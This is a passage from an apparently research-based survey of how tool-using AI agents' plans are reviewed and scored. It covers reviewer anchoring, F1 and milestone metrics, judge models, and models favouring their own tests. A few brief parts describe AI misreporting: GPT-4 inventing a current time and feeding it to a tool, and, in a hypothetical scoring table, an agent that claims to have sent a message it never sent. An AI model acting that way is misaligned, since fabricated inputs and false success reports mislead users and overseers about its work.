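Reviewers in a hand-filtering project see the proposed plan before they have formed their own view. Experiments on other kinds of labelling suggest that this matters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered study, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from recorded community conversations, many about vaccine decisions. Some workers saw labels suggested by a model and others saw none.

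The group then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The largest rise, from 0.20 to 0.76, was on a label for health education and support. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels.

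The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five people assigned to an excerpt was 8% when they worked without help and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A high kappa among reviewers who have all seen the same plan may partly reflect this effect.

A model's suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. The specialists' agreement with GPT-4, measured by a version of kappa for two raters, averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

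In an earlier stage of the study, the specialists drew up the list of topics themselves. The pair who saw GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its suggestions and settled on 12 topics, while the pair without it found 27. With so few people, chance may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that reviewers are better at trimming a proposal than at noticing what it lacks. Reviewers checking a plan might likewise overlook a missing step.

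One study found only a small effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two people correct a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, then label without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell slightly, and the group concluded that the blind procedure wasn't worth the extra time.

None of these studies tested plan checking. Their tasks were subjective, and many excerpts had several defensible answers, which makes it easier for a suggestion to sway people. Plans often have faults that a careful reader can demonstrate, such as a search that runs before its input exists. Suggestions could therefore have less effect on people checking plans, although they may still make reviewers overlook other plans that would work equally well.

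### Experiments on checking plans

At least two studies have asked people to judge plans directly. In the larger one, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. On average, about 87% of the 127 participants who could not edit the plans trusted the correct ones, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones.

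Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, because some flawed plans worked. One for paying a credit card bill led to the right outcome in more than 70% of runs. The clearest test was a request for two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, although the participants' tutorial had explained that the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Without editing, the plan never worked, but 89% of people in one group and 80% in the other trusted it.

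That is close to the 90% approval assumed for convincing errors in the example above. However, the participants were crowdworkers with no particular training in planning, and computer science students might have done better.

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller study in which 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong, and people judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly, or 76%. They averaged 1.76, or 88%, for a conventional planning program whose plans were always right. If people approved GPT-4o's correct plans at that 88% rate, they must have approved about 36% of its wrong ones.

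Accuracy rose to 88% when participants read an explanation before deciding that stated whether GPT-4o's plan was right and, if it was wrong, why. Participants therefore did better when told the answer, though some still decided wrongly. This doesn't show that a model's own account of its plan would help a reviewer.

Presenting an agent's steps more clearly may not make people's checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, participants missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

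### What a unanimity rule throws away

Of the 2,862 items that the m&m's reviewers rejected, about 1,610 were splits, by the calculation above, so more than half had at least one reviewer's approval. Some of those plans were surely wrong, but others may have been correct plans for ambiguous requests, or plans that took more effort to follow.

Suppose a set contains equal numbers of easy and hard items, all with correct plans. Each reviewer approves 95% of the easy plans but only 70% of the hard ones, because a long chain of calls has more steps to doubt. Three reviewers then unanimously approve 86% of the easy items and 34% of the hard ones. The share of hard items falls from half before the review to 29% afterwards. Candidates will score higher on the filtered set even though the review removed no errors.

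The published figures for m&m's don't break down the votes by plan length, so we can't tell whether this happened there. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in grammar tests that ask a model to choose between two nearly identical sentences. A language model did the filtering in that study, so the result doesn't apply directly to human reviewers.

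If a request has two reasonable readings and the test set accepts only one plan, a good agent may fail for choosing the other reading. Removing ambiguous items avoids this problem. But users do make ambiguous requests, and a set without them can't measure how an agent handles them.

In the example with 60% correct plans, a majority rule (two approvals out of three) would keep 97% of the correct plans, compared with 73% under unanimity. If all errors are equally visible, it would also raise the share of wrong plans among those kept from 0.7% to 6.7%. If a quarter of the wrong plans look right to everyone, the share would rise only from 15% to 18%. Unanimity therefore helps most against careless errors that a second look would catch, and much less against convincing ones.

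The same rule can make an automatic judge look better than it is. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in long tasks, two people reviewed 216 trajectories to check a model that scores them. The comparison left out the six cases on which they disagreed. Leaving out six cases makes little difference, but the same procedure would have left out more than a third of the m&m's items.

### Approve, correct or write first

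Reviewers can repair a faulty item instead of discarding it. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had people repair the plans, which let them keep requests that the generator could not solve alone. The set has 485 requests, and its tools include web search, a calculator and stock prices.

For each request, a language model first outlined which tools to call and in what order, and an annotator approved or changed the outline. The model then proposed one step at a time, giving its reasoning, a tool and the tool's input. The annotator marked each part correct or incorrect and rewrote any incorrect parts, and the model continued from the corrected version until they reached a final answer. This produced 1,731 step labels as well as the answers.

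Correcting a plan has two advantages over giving it a single yes or no. The tools run as the annotator works, so the annotator sees an empty or absurd result immediately. The annotator also has to judge every step, which makes it harder to approve a plan just because it looks reasonable overall.

Checking by hand doesn't remove the model's influence. Annotators marked a step correct if it was a reasonable move towards the answer, so they could accept a workable but roundabout route from the model. The quality of corrections also depends on the editor's skill. When He and colleagues let participants edit plans, the three plans that started out perfect fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point quality scale. The flawed currency plan improved only from 2.0 to about 2.4. Nath and colleagues had three trusted annotators recheck the whole set to guard against bad edits.

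They then ran four models on the set and reviewed again every item on which all four disagreed with the answer key. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses any error in the key that even one of the models also makes. The corrections are therefore more likely to raise these models' scores than to lower them.

A review is more independent if the reviewer sees only the request and the list of tools, and writes a plan before seeing the reference plan. For the kimono request, a reviewer might use image captioning instead of classification. The reviewer can then ask whether one plan is wrong, both work, or the request is unclear. A reviewer who only approves the reference plan may never think of captioning.

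Several projects describe their checks as blind but hide something other than the agent's plan. The three experts who labelled 100 trajectories for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did not see the judge model's verdicts, but they had to see the agent's trajectories to label them. Hiding the verdicts prevents reviewers from copying the judge, but a convincing plan could still mislead them.

Annotators who write plans also need to agree on what makes a good plan. In *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026), in-house staff had to write the best and shortest plan that answered the request, with the correct tool for each piece of data and no redundant steps. Without such rules, two people may write different plans just because one likes to summarise a text before using it.

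None of these projects used the same plans to compare approval, correction and having reviewers write their own plan first. The support for writing first comes from the anchoring experiments and from the argument that reviewers can't copy a plan they haven't seen.

### What the checking costs

Checking by hand takes many hours even when each rating is quick. The m&m's review needed 13,281 ratings, or about 15 for each of the 882 items in the evaluation set. At an assumed two minutes per rating, the reviewers spent about 440 hours, or half an hour for each item kept.

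The studies differ on how much time a model's suggestions save. Langner and colleagues' annotators needed about 50% more time without suggestions. Choi and colleagues' specialists worked at 96 words a minute alone and 225 with suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

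A team that can't write blind plans for a whole set can write them for a random sample of the approved items. If reviewers find no wrong plans in 100, the true share is probably below about 4%. If they find 15, it probably lies between 9% and 23%. Checking a sample doesn't remove errors from the rest of the set, but it gives an estimate of how many remain, which the reviewers' votes can't provide.

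A team can also check its reviewers by mixing some deliberately wrong plans into the review and counting how many get through. The errors have to be convincing, or the reviewers will look better than they are. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used planted errors to study how people rely on AI plans for writing tasks. The researchers told GPT-4o to include a particular kind of error, such as a missing essential step, then inspected the results by hand and avoided mistakes that were too obvious.

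### What to report about the reviewers

Thomas and colleagues want researchers to report the raters' expertise, how they developed the labelling rules and how they settled disagreements. They are wary of papers that only say the raters discussed their differences until they reached a certain kappa, since the discussion may have hidden real ambiguity. For test sets of plans, their advice and the problems above suggest the following standard:

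| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The reviewers' number, training and ties to the project | Some errors are visible only to people who know the tools or the field |
| What they saw, and in what order | Seeing the plan first may influence their judgment, and reading alone misses faults in execution |
| The exact question and the rules for borderline cases | "Could work" and "solves the request perfectly" lead to different sets |
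| The number of items with three, two, one and no approvals, by length of plan | Readers can calculate kappa and see whether hard items disappeared |
| How many items the team corrected, discarded or settled by discussion | Each choice changes the set in a different way |
| Results for planted errors or a blind sample | These give an estimate of how many wrong plans survived |

Ma and colleagues report more than many projects do, including the reviewers' background, the rating question and the agreement of every pair. Readers can use those figures to work out how many items the reviewers disagreed on, but not which ones. Publishing the individual votes would take almost no extra work, and it would let other researchers identify the 1,610 disputed items and find out how many of them had correct plans.

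## How is an agent's plan scored against the reference plan?

Testers can compare a plan with the reference plan tool by tool, link by link or argument by argument. They can also ignore the plan and check what the agent achieved. The published scores for one set of plans that GPT-4 wrote in 2024 range from about 15% to 98%, depending on the scoring method.

### One plan, seven scores

Suppose the user with the kimono photo wants a short answer. The reference plan now has three steps: classify the photo (A), search Wikipedia for the label (B) and summarise the article (C). A candidate plan has only A and C, so the summariser receives the classifier's label instead of an article.

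Most plan measures count how many items the two plans share, then combine two fractions into an F1 score:

```
precision = matching items / items in the candidate's plan
recall    = matching items / items in the reference plan
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Tool F1 compares tool names. Both of the candidate's tools are in the reference, so precision is 1. The candidate includes two of the three required tools, so recall is 2/3 and tool F1 is 0.8.

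The other F1 measures use the same formula with different items. Link F1, also called edge F1, counts pairs of tools where one feeds its output to the next. For argument-name F1, Ma and colleagues count each tool together with the names of its arguments. Argument-value F1 counts each tool, argument name and value as one item, so all three must match.

Three other measures don't use F1. Normalized edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the candidate's tool sequence into the reference, divided here by the length of the longer sequence. Lower is better. Exact plan match is 1 if the whole tool sequence matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Executability is 1 if the plan runs without an error, and it doesn't require a reference plan.

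| Measure | What matches | Score for A, C |
|---|---|---|
| Tool F1 | Both tools, out of three required | 0.8 |
| Link F1 | Nothing: the candidate has A→C, the reference A→B and B→C | 0 |
| Argument-name F1 | Both steps, out of three required | 0.8 |
| Argument-value F1 | Only the photo's file name, because the summariser takes its text from A instead of B | 0.4 |
| Normalized edit distance | One missing step, divided by three | 0.33 |
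| Exact plan match | The sequences differ | 0 |
| Executability | Both calls run | 1 |

The plan is useless to the user, who would get a summary of the word "kimono". Link F1 and exact match reflect this, but tool F1 makes the plan look mostly right. Other mistakes affect the measures differently:

| Candidate's plan | Tool F1 | Link F1 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (stops early) | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
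| A, C, B (wrong order) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A, D, C (a different tool in place of B) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C, D (an extra step) | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

All four plans score 0 on exact match. The plan in the wrong order gets a perfect tool F1, because this metric compares the tools as unordered sets. For the same reason, tool F1 is the same whether a plan calls a downloader once or twice, which was the error in the TaskBench item with two recordings. In the third case, a single different tool breaks both links, which lowers link F1 severely even if D would do B's job equally well.

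### GPT-4's scores on m&m's

Ma and colleagues calculated all these measures for the same 882 items. The figures below are for a 2024 version of GPT-4 that wrote whole plans at once:

| Measure | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Executable plans | 97.7% |
| Argument-name F1 | 89.8 |
| Tool F1 | 88.5 |
| Link F1 | 78.8 |
| Exact match of the tool sequence | 70.6% |
| Argument-value F1 | 51.0 |
| Exact match of tools, argument names and values | about 15% |

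GPT-4's average edit distance was 11%. Whenever it chose the right sequence of tools, it also used the right argument names, so most of the drop at the bottom of the table comes from the argument values.

Many of the values that exact matching marked wrong were probably fine. For example, it rejects a request to an image generator for "a friendly shark for the cover of a children's book" if the reference asks for "a child-friendly book cover image of a shark". Ma and colleagues also tried a looser rule for text, which accepts a value if it entails the reference value, meaning that the reference value must be true if the candidate's is. Under this rule, 41% to 43% of GPT-4's plans matched in full, depending on the feedback it received. More than a quarter of its plans failed the strict comparison only because of their wording. For this reason, the group warns readers about argument-value F1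 and leaves it out of its main results.

Shen and colleagues, whose measures Ma's group adapted, found a similar gap between tool and link scores in TaskBench. With the Hugging Face tools, GPT-4's tool F1 was 81.5 and its link F1 was 54.7. With the everyday services, its scores on branching plans were 96.4 for tools and 42.0 for links. Those services can come in any order, so many of the links marked wrong may be harmless differences, such as ordering a taxi before booking a restaurant.

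The measures may still be good enough to rank models. Shen and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings and report average rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.78, using two different formulas, where 1 means identical rankings. However, the models they tested ranged from GPT-4 to small open models that scored far lower, and almost any sensible measure would rank them correctly. The choice of measure matters more when two models perform similarly, or when someone wants to know how often a plan is right.

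### Why a plan that runs can still be wrong

A call runs if the tool exists and accepts its input, whether or not the input makes sense for the request. The summariser accepts any text, including the single word "kimono". Ma and colleagues also wrote a program that checks whether each tool exists, whether it can accept the previous tool's output and whether the argument names are right. The plan A, C would pass all three checks, because none of them depends on what the user wanted.

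Making plans more executable can make them less correct. When the group sent this program's error messages back to Llama-2-13B, a small open model, the share of executable plans rose from 38% to 68%, but tool F1 fell from 42.3 to 38.8. Models sometimes replaced or removed correct tools while fixing another error.

People judged the output of GPT-4's plans on 85 items whose reference plans gave reasonable results, and accepted 70% on average. This is much lower than the 97.7% of plans that ran, though the comparison is inexact because the sample is small and selected.

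Some calls run but return nothing useful. He, Dai and colleagues (2026) built *TRAJECT-Bench* on 1,228 web tools, after trying each one and discarding those that failed. Even so, one of their published reference trajectories includes a request for hotel reviews that returned only a message that none were found.

On m&m's, 97.7% of GPT-4's plans ran without an error, but 70.6% used the same sequence of tools as the reference, so at least 27% ran without an error but used a different sequence. Some of those plans were wrong, and others may have been good plans that were missing from the test set.

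### When several plans are correct

Ma and colleagues dealt with this by also accepting plans that replace tools with their approved substitutes. If the tools in a plan have a₁, a₂ and so on approved substitutes, the number of alternative plans is

```
(1 + a₁) × (1 + a₂) × ... − 1
```

Image classification has three approved substitutes and text generation has none, so a plan that uses both has three alternatives (4 × 1 − 1).

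Accepting the alternatives raised GPT-4's exact match by 1.8 percentage points, to 72.4%, and that of the weaker Mixtral-8x7B by 4.1 points, to 49.9%. Matching a single plan therefore slightly exaggerated GPT-4's lead over Mixtral. The gains are small, but they count only the listed alternatives, so the number of wrongly rejected plans could be higher.

TRAJECT-Bench (He et al.) changed the tools instead of the answer key. If several tools did the same job, such as searching for flights, it kept only one, so that each request would have one correct set of tools. This makes scoring simpler, but real agents often have to choose between overlapping tools.

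It also leaves some ambiguity, because the group kept similar tools that take different inputs. In one published request, the user asks for the current weather, a short-term forecast and "a quick read on recent air pollution". The reference plan uses a tool for historical pollution data, and the group counts a model's choice of the current-data tool as a mistake. But today's figure might well satisfy that user, so it's hard to say whether the model or the label is wrong.

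#### Steps that can come in any order

Even when the tools are agreed on, the order of some steps may not matter. Three independent searches can run in six orders, so scoring against a reference plan that fixes one order would mark the other five wrong. A better reference plan specifies only the necessary ordering constraints, such as running the classifier before the search that uses its label. This is called a partial order because it orders only some pairs of steps.

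TRAJECT-Bench uses a simple reference plan, which is an unordered set of calls if they don't depend on each other and a chain if each call needs the previous one's result.

#### Milestones

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, go further and specify only the key events of a task. In one of their examples, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. The agent has to discover this, turn the service on and send the message. The reference contains four events, or milestones:

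1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent can look up the contact first or turn the service on first. It can also try to send the message, get an error, fix the setting and try again. All of these routes can earn full marks.

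To calculate a score, a program compares every turn of the trajectory with every milestone and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that gives the highest average similarity without breaking the required order. The test can also define minefields, which are events that must not happen:

```
score = highest average similarity to the milestones,
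        or 0 if any minefield event occurred
```

An agent that finds the contact and turns on the service but never tries to send the message scores about 0.5, assuming none of its turns resembles the last two milestones. This partial credit helps locate the failure, but the user's message was never sent.

Minefields are mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one such task, the agent has to work out a time difference but has no tool that gives the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to the calculation tool, so it scored 0. The weakness of these tasks is that a model can do well on them by doing very little. Mistral-7B, a small model that often failed to call tools at all, averaged 76.8 out of 100 on them and 9.5 on tasks that needed several tool calls. GPT-4o, the best model overall in that test, scored 42.0 on the tasks that can't be completed and 80.1 on those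 that needed several calls.

Milestones can also exclude valid routes. An agent that got the phone number without searching the contacts would miss milestone 2 and could lose up to a quarter of the marks, even if the message arrived. Lu and colleagues had two experts create the 1,032 tasks, with one writing each task and the other playing the agent to test its milestones. The group says this work takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the test hard to expand.

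### Scoring one step at a time

A single score for a whole plan doesn't show where the plan went wrong. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests six abilities separately: making a plan, reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool, filling in its arguments, writing the call in the right format and judging the tool's reply. Language models wrote the requests and solutions, and people kept 553 of 1,500. The group then split these into 23,305 small questions.

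For several of the abilities, the tester gives the model the request and the first part of the reference path, then asks for what comes next. The model always starts from a correct position, so an early mistake can't affect the later steps. The questions also use recorded tool replies, so a web service failure can't lower the score.

The planning test still asks for a complete plan, but it is more forgiving than an exact match. A program first measures how similar each of the candidate's steps is to each reference step, using a model that compares the meaning of short texts:

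```
similarity = 0.75 × similarity of the tool names
           + 0.25 × similarity of the arguments
```

Two steps can match if their similarity passes a threshold of 0.7. The program pairs up the steps and finds the longest series of pairs that is in the same order in both plans. If that series has *l* steps, then

```
precision  = l / steps in the candidate's plan
recall     = l / steps in the reference plan
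plan score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If only identical tools match and the reference plan is A, B, C, the plan A, C scores 0.8. The plan C, A scores only 0.4, because just one of its two steps can be in the right order. Tool F1 is 0.8 for both plans.

A plan with the right tools in the right order can get full marks even if its arguments are entirely wrong. Under these weights, identical tool names give a similarity of 0.75 even when the arguments have nothing in common, and that is above the threshold. T-Eval tests arguments separately, so readers need to consider its planning score together with that result.

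The format of the plan can also affect the score. WizardLM-70B, an open model from 2023, scored 81.5 on planning when it wrote one step per line and 42.7 when it had to use JSON, a structured format that software can read. A test that used only JSON would have greatly understated the model's planning ability.

Because every question starts from the correct path, step-by-step scores are weak evidence of whether an agent would reach the end by itself. GPT-4 chose the right next tool 86.6% of the time in T-Eval's JSON format. Assuming independent mistakes and no recovery, it would get six such choices in a row right only 42% of the time. A real agent may do better by noticing and correcting its errors, but T-Eval's separate questions can't measure this. They also can't credit an agent that would have taken a different, equally good path from the start.

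### What TRAJECT-Bench found

TRAJECT-Bench, by He and colleagues, has more than 5,600 requests and scores both the agent's tool calls (its trajectory) and its final answer. Exact match requires the right set of tool names, and inclusion is the share of the required tools that the model chose. A separate measure compares the arguments after a program has standardised details such as date formats. A language model also rates how well the trajectory would satisfy the request and decides whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer.

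For tasks with independent calls, the group wrote two requests for the same set of tools. The simple version states what is needed, for example that the hotels should be sorted by review score. The hard version only implies it, perhaps by asking for a place that past guests loved. The results below are for models from 2025:

| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Correct answers, hard |
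|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |

Indirect wording roughly halved the best models' exact-match scores, although the required tools were the same. The weaker models still found more than half of the tools but rarely the complete set. Dependence between steps made less difference. On chains of calls, Claude 4 scored 81.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.7%, and both scored about 71% on 200 travel tasks that combined chains with independent calls. All models did worse as tasks needed more tools, and scores fell most steeply between three and five tools.

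The group also gave the model only 20 tools, which a search program picked by comparing the request with the tool descriptions. On hard requests, this program found only about 58% of the necessary tools, and Claude 4's exact match fell from 44.5% to about 3%. Since a plan needs at least three tools and fails if any is missing, a score like this mostly measures how well the search program finds the necessary tools.

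The last column of the table suggests that requiring a path match rejects some good work. GPT-5 mini used exactly the reference tools for 15.5% of the hard requests but answered 38% correctly, so for at least 22.5% of them it reached a correct answer with a different set of tools. Some of those sets were probably valid alternatives. In other cases the model may have added an unnecessary call or already known the answer, which is one reason the group gives for not relying on final answers alone.

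An agent can also choose the right tools and still give a wrong answer. On the mixed travel tasks, GPT-5 mini chose exactly the right tools 55.5% of the time and answered correctly 50.5% of the time, so in at least 5% of cases it had the right tools but a wrong answer. Exact match compares only tool names, so a wrong date or city in the arguments doesn't affect the score.

### Using a model as the judge

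A judge model can assess whether an unfamiliar plan would work, so it doesn't need a list of every correct path. It can also grade free-text answers, which is hard to do with a fixed rule. But like people, it can approve a wrong plan that reads well, and it may give its own output higher scores.

In TRAJECT-Bench, the judge's ratings closely followed exact-match scores. The judge gave Claude 4's trajectories an average of 8.5 (apparently out of 10) on simple requests and 4.9 on hard ones, while the model's exact-match scores were 84.6% and 44.5%. Two smaller judge models gave averages within 0.12 points of the original judge's. TRAJECT-Bench concludes that the judge is a good substitute for exact match when no reference exists.

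This agreement offers limited reassurance, because two scorers can have the same average and still disagree about many individual plans. If exact match rejects valid alternatives, a good judge should rate plans higher than exact match does. The judge gave GPT-5 mini's hard trajectories an average of 1.7, although 38% of the model's answers were correct. The judge may have correctly marked down answers that the tools didn't support, but it may also have rejected some workable paths.

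In T-Eval, Chen and colleagues found that their step-by-step scores disagreed with GPT-4's judgments of final answers. GPT-4 preferred the small model Qwen-7B's answers to GPT-3.5's 52% of the time, but on T-Eval's own questions Qwen-7B scored 59.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 84.0. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that judging whole answers is sometimes inaccurate. That may be true, but a model can also write a good answer after clumsy steps, so both results could be accurate measures of different things.

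### Choosing a scorer

A final-state check looks at what the agent changed, so it needs neither path matching nor judgement. ToolSandbox's fourth milestone and TASTE's database comparison both work this way. We can compare the approaches on several imagined runs of the text-message task. Here the path matcher requires the same tool names in one fixed order (turn on the service, search the contacts, send the message), and the state check is ToolSandbox's fourth milestone alone.

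| What the agent does | Path matcher | Milestones | State check | Judge that reads the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the contacts first, then completes the task | Fails | Full marks | Passes | Should pass |
| Tries to send, gets an error, fixes the setting and retries | Fails | Full marks | Passes | Should pass |
| Makes the right calls but sends the wrong text | Passes | Partial marks | Fails | Should fail, if it notices |
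| Sends the right message, then sends it to a second person too | Fails | Full marks, unless a minefield forbids it | Passes | Should fail, if it notices |
| Never sends the message but tells the user it did | Fails | Partial marks | Fails | Should fail, but may pass if it trusts the reply |

The state check misses the serious error in the fourth run because it only tests whether the required message exists. Comparing the whole database with the expected one would catch the extra message, but not harm that leaves no trace in the database, such as reading private data without a reason. A full comparison also doesn't verify that the agent gave the user correct information, and when the right response is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing passes.

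For tasks that change something, the best main score is usually a comparison of the full final state, together with a list of forbidden actions. For tasks that change nothing, like the kimono request, testers have to check the answer itself, with a judge if there is no fixed wording to compare. Path measures are more useful for finding out why an agent failed. If tool F1 is high and link F1 is low, the agent probably picks the right tools but connects them incorrectly, or the reference plan requires an order that doesn't matter. Reading a few of the rejected plans will usually show which explanation is right.

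## Does the test favour the model that wrote it?

GPT-4 wrote the requests and plans in TaskBench, and it also came first on the test. It may have been the best planner, but a test is circular if the model being tested also wrote the tasks and determined what counts as a good plan, because the result then depends partly on that model's own judgement. Researchers have measured this self-bias in mathematics, general knowledge and translation, where it can change which model comes first, but there is very little direct evidence about tool plans.

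A model can gain an advantage on a test it wrote through the topics, wording or labels. It may choose topics it handles well, such as booking flights rather than editing audio. It may phrase requests in a way that it can easily interpret. It may also write a wrong reference plan and make the same mistake when tested, in which case its answer is marked correct and a better model's correct answer is marked wrong.

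### How wrong labels produce a false lead

Suppose the reference plan is wrong for a share e of the items. When tested, the generator matches these wrong plans with probability r, and a rival matches them with probability s. On the remaining items both models have the same success rate, a. Their scores are

```
generator = (1 − e) × a + e × r
rival     = (1 − e) × a + e × s
false gap = e × (r − s)
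```

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the generator matches 70% of those wrong labels (r = 0.7) while the rival matches 10% (s = 0.1). The false gap is then 0.10 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.06, or 6 points. If both models solve 80% of the correctly labelled items, the generator scores 79% and the rival 73%.

A gap like this can hide a real difference in skill. With these figures, the rival would have to score 6.7 points higher than the generator on the correctly labelled items to match its overall score (0.06 / 0.9). A very good rival is also unlikely to repeat the generator's mistakes, so its s will be close to zero.

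*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), a model-written test of engineering knowledge, defends its answer key by arguing that errors in it affect all models equally and so don't distort rankings. That is true only if r equals s. Models from the generator's family may come close to meeting this condition, since they probably share some of its misunderstandings. In that case the wrong labels favour the whole family over other models.

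### Self-bias in mathematics and general knowledge

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven language models write multiple-choice tests and then take one another's. They compared the results with scores on two human-written tests, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Some tests are harder than others, so the group first divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models:

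```
relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models
self-bias      = relative score on the model's own test
                 − relative score on the human-written test
```

For example, a model might score 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, while the reference models average 60% on both. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10, which equals 6 percentage points at that average.

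The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models did better on the human-written tests than on nearly all the generated ones, which made their self-bias look small or negative. Yuan and colleagues attribute these higher scores to contamination, meaning the models had seen the human-written questions in training. A statistical check supported this explanation for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

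This makes the figures for individual models unreliable, but it shouldn't affect the averages. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any one test average exactly 1. A model that gains from having seen the human-written questions lowers the relative scores of the others by the same total amount. Differences in skill also cancel out, because each model appears once as the author. The average of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group's average on their own tests.

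The group then estimated how much each route contributes. For wording, each model rephrased the human-written questions, and the group checked whether its relative score rose. For labels, each model supplied the answer key to the human-written questions. For topics, people would have had to rephrase and answer the questions each model had written. That was too much work, so the group used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

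| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| From topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Wrong labels as a share of the three parts | 67% | 80% |

Wrong labels were clearly the largest source, but the percentages are rough. In mathematics the three parts add up to 0.137, a third more than the total they should explain. One possible reason is that models in the label experiment answered questions they had not chosen. A model that writes its own questions can avoid those it finds difficult, so it may produce fewer wrong labels.

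Using o3-mini affects only the estimate of topic bias. Two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also come from OpenAI. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as they do, the experiment will count some of their label bias as topic bias. The estimate of label bias doesn't have this problem because it used the human answer keys for comparison.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models on average agree with their own labels at least as often as with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. If T models answer a question, and p_i(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y, then

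```
average agreement with own labels
  − average agreement with a random member's labels
  = 1/(2T²) × sum over all i, j and y of [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²
```

On average, models match their own labels at least as often as they match those of a randomly chosen model, because the difference is a sum of squares and can't be negative. Suppose model A answers X 90% of the time and Y 10%, while model B picks each half the time. A matches its own labels 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and B matches its own 50% of the time, for an average of 66%. With labels from a randomly chosen model, the average is 58%. Only A benefits, since B scores 50% whichever model writes the labels. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model can gain just by being consistent.

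### When a model writes the test and marks it

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, which has no single correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the author of the text marked the translations. The group turned the marks into ranks, where 1 is best, and averaged them:

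| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked itself first. Claude came last on both of the other models' tests, yet it won its own by the widest margin.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude this is 1.12 − 1.67, or −0.55. To measure only the effect of writing the test, they replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts.

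| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Judged translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Letting the model that wrote the texts also judge the translations increased the bias significantly for all three models. The evidence is mixed on the group's claim that the effects of writing and judging compound. Gemini and GPT favoured themselves more when they only judged, using translations of human-written texts, than when they both wrote and judged. The texts were different, so the comparison is inexact, but it gives no sign that the two effects simply add up. The effect of writing alone was also not statistically significant for Claude.

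This experiment had no independent ranking by people. It treated the average of the other two models' assessments as the truth, so it measured how far a model's assessment of itself differed from theirs.

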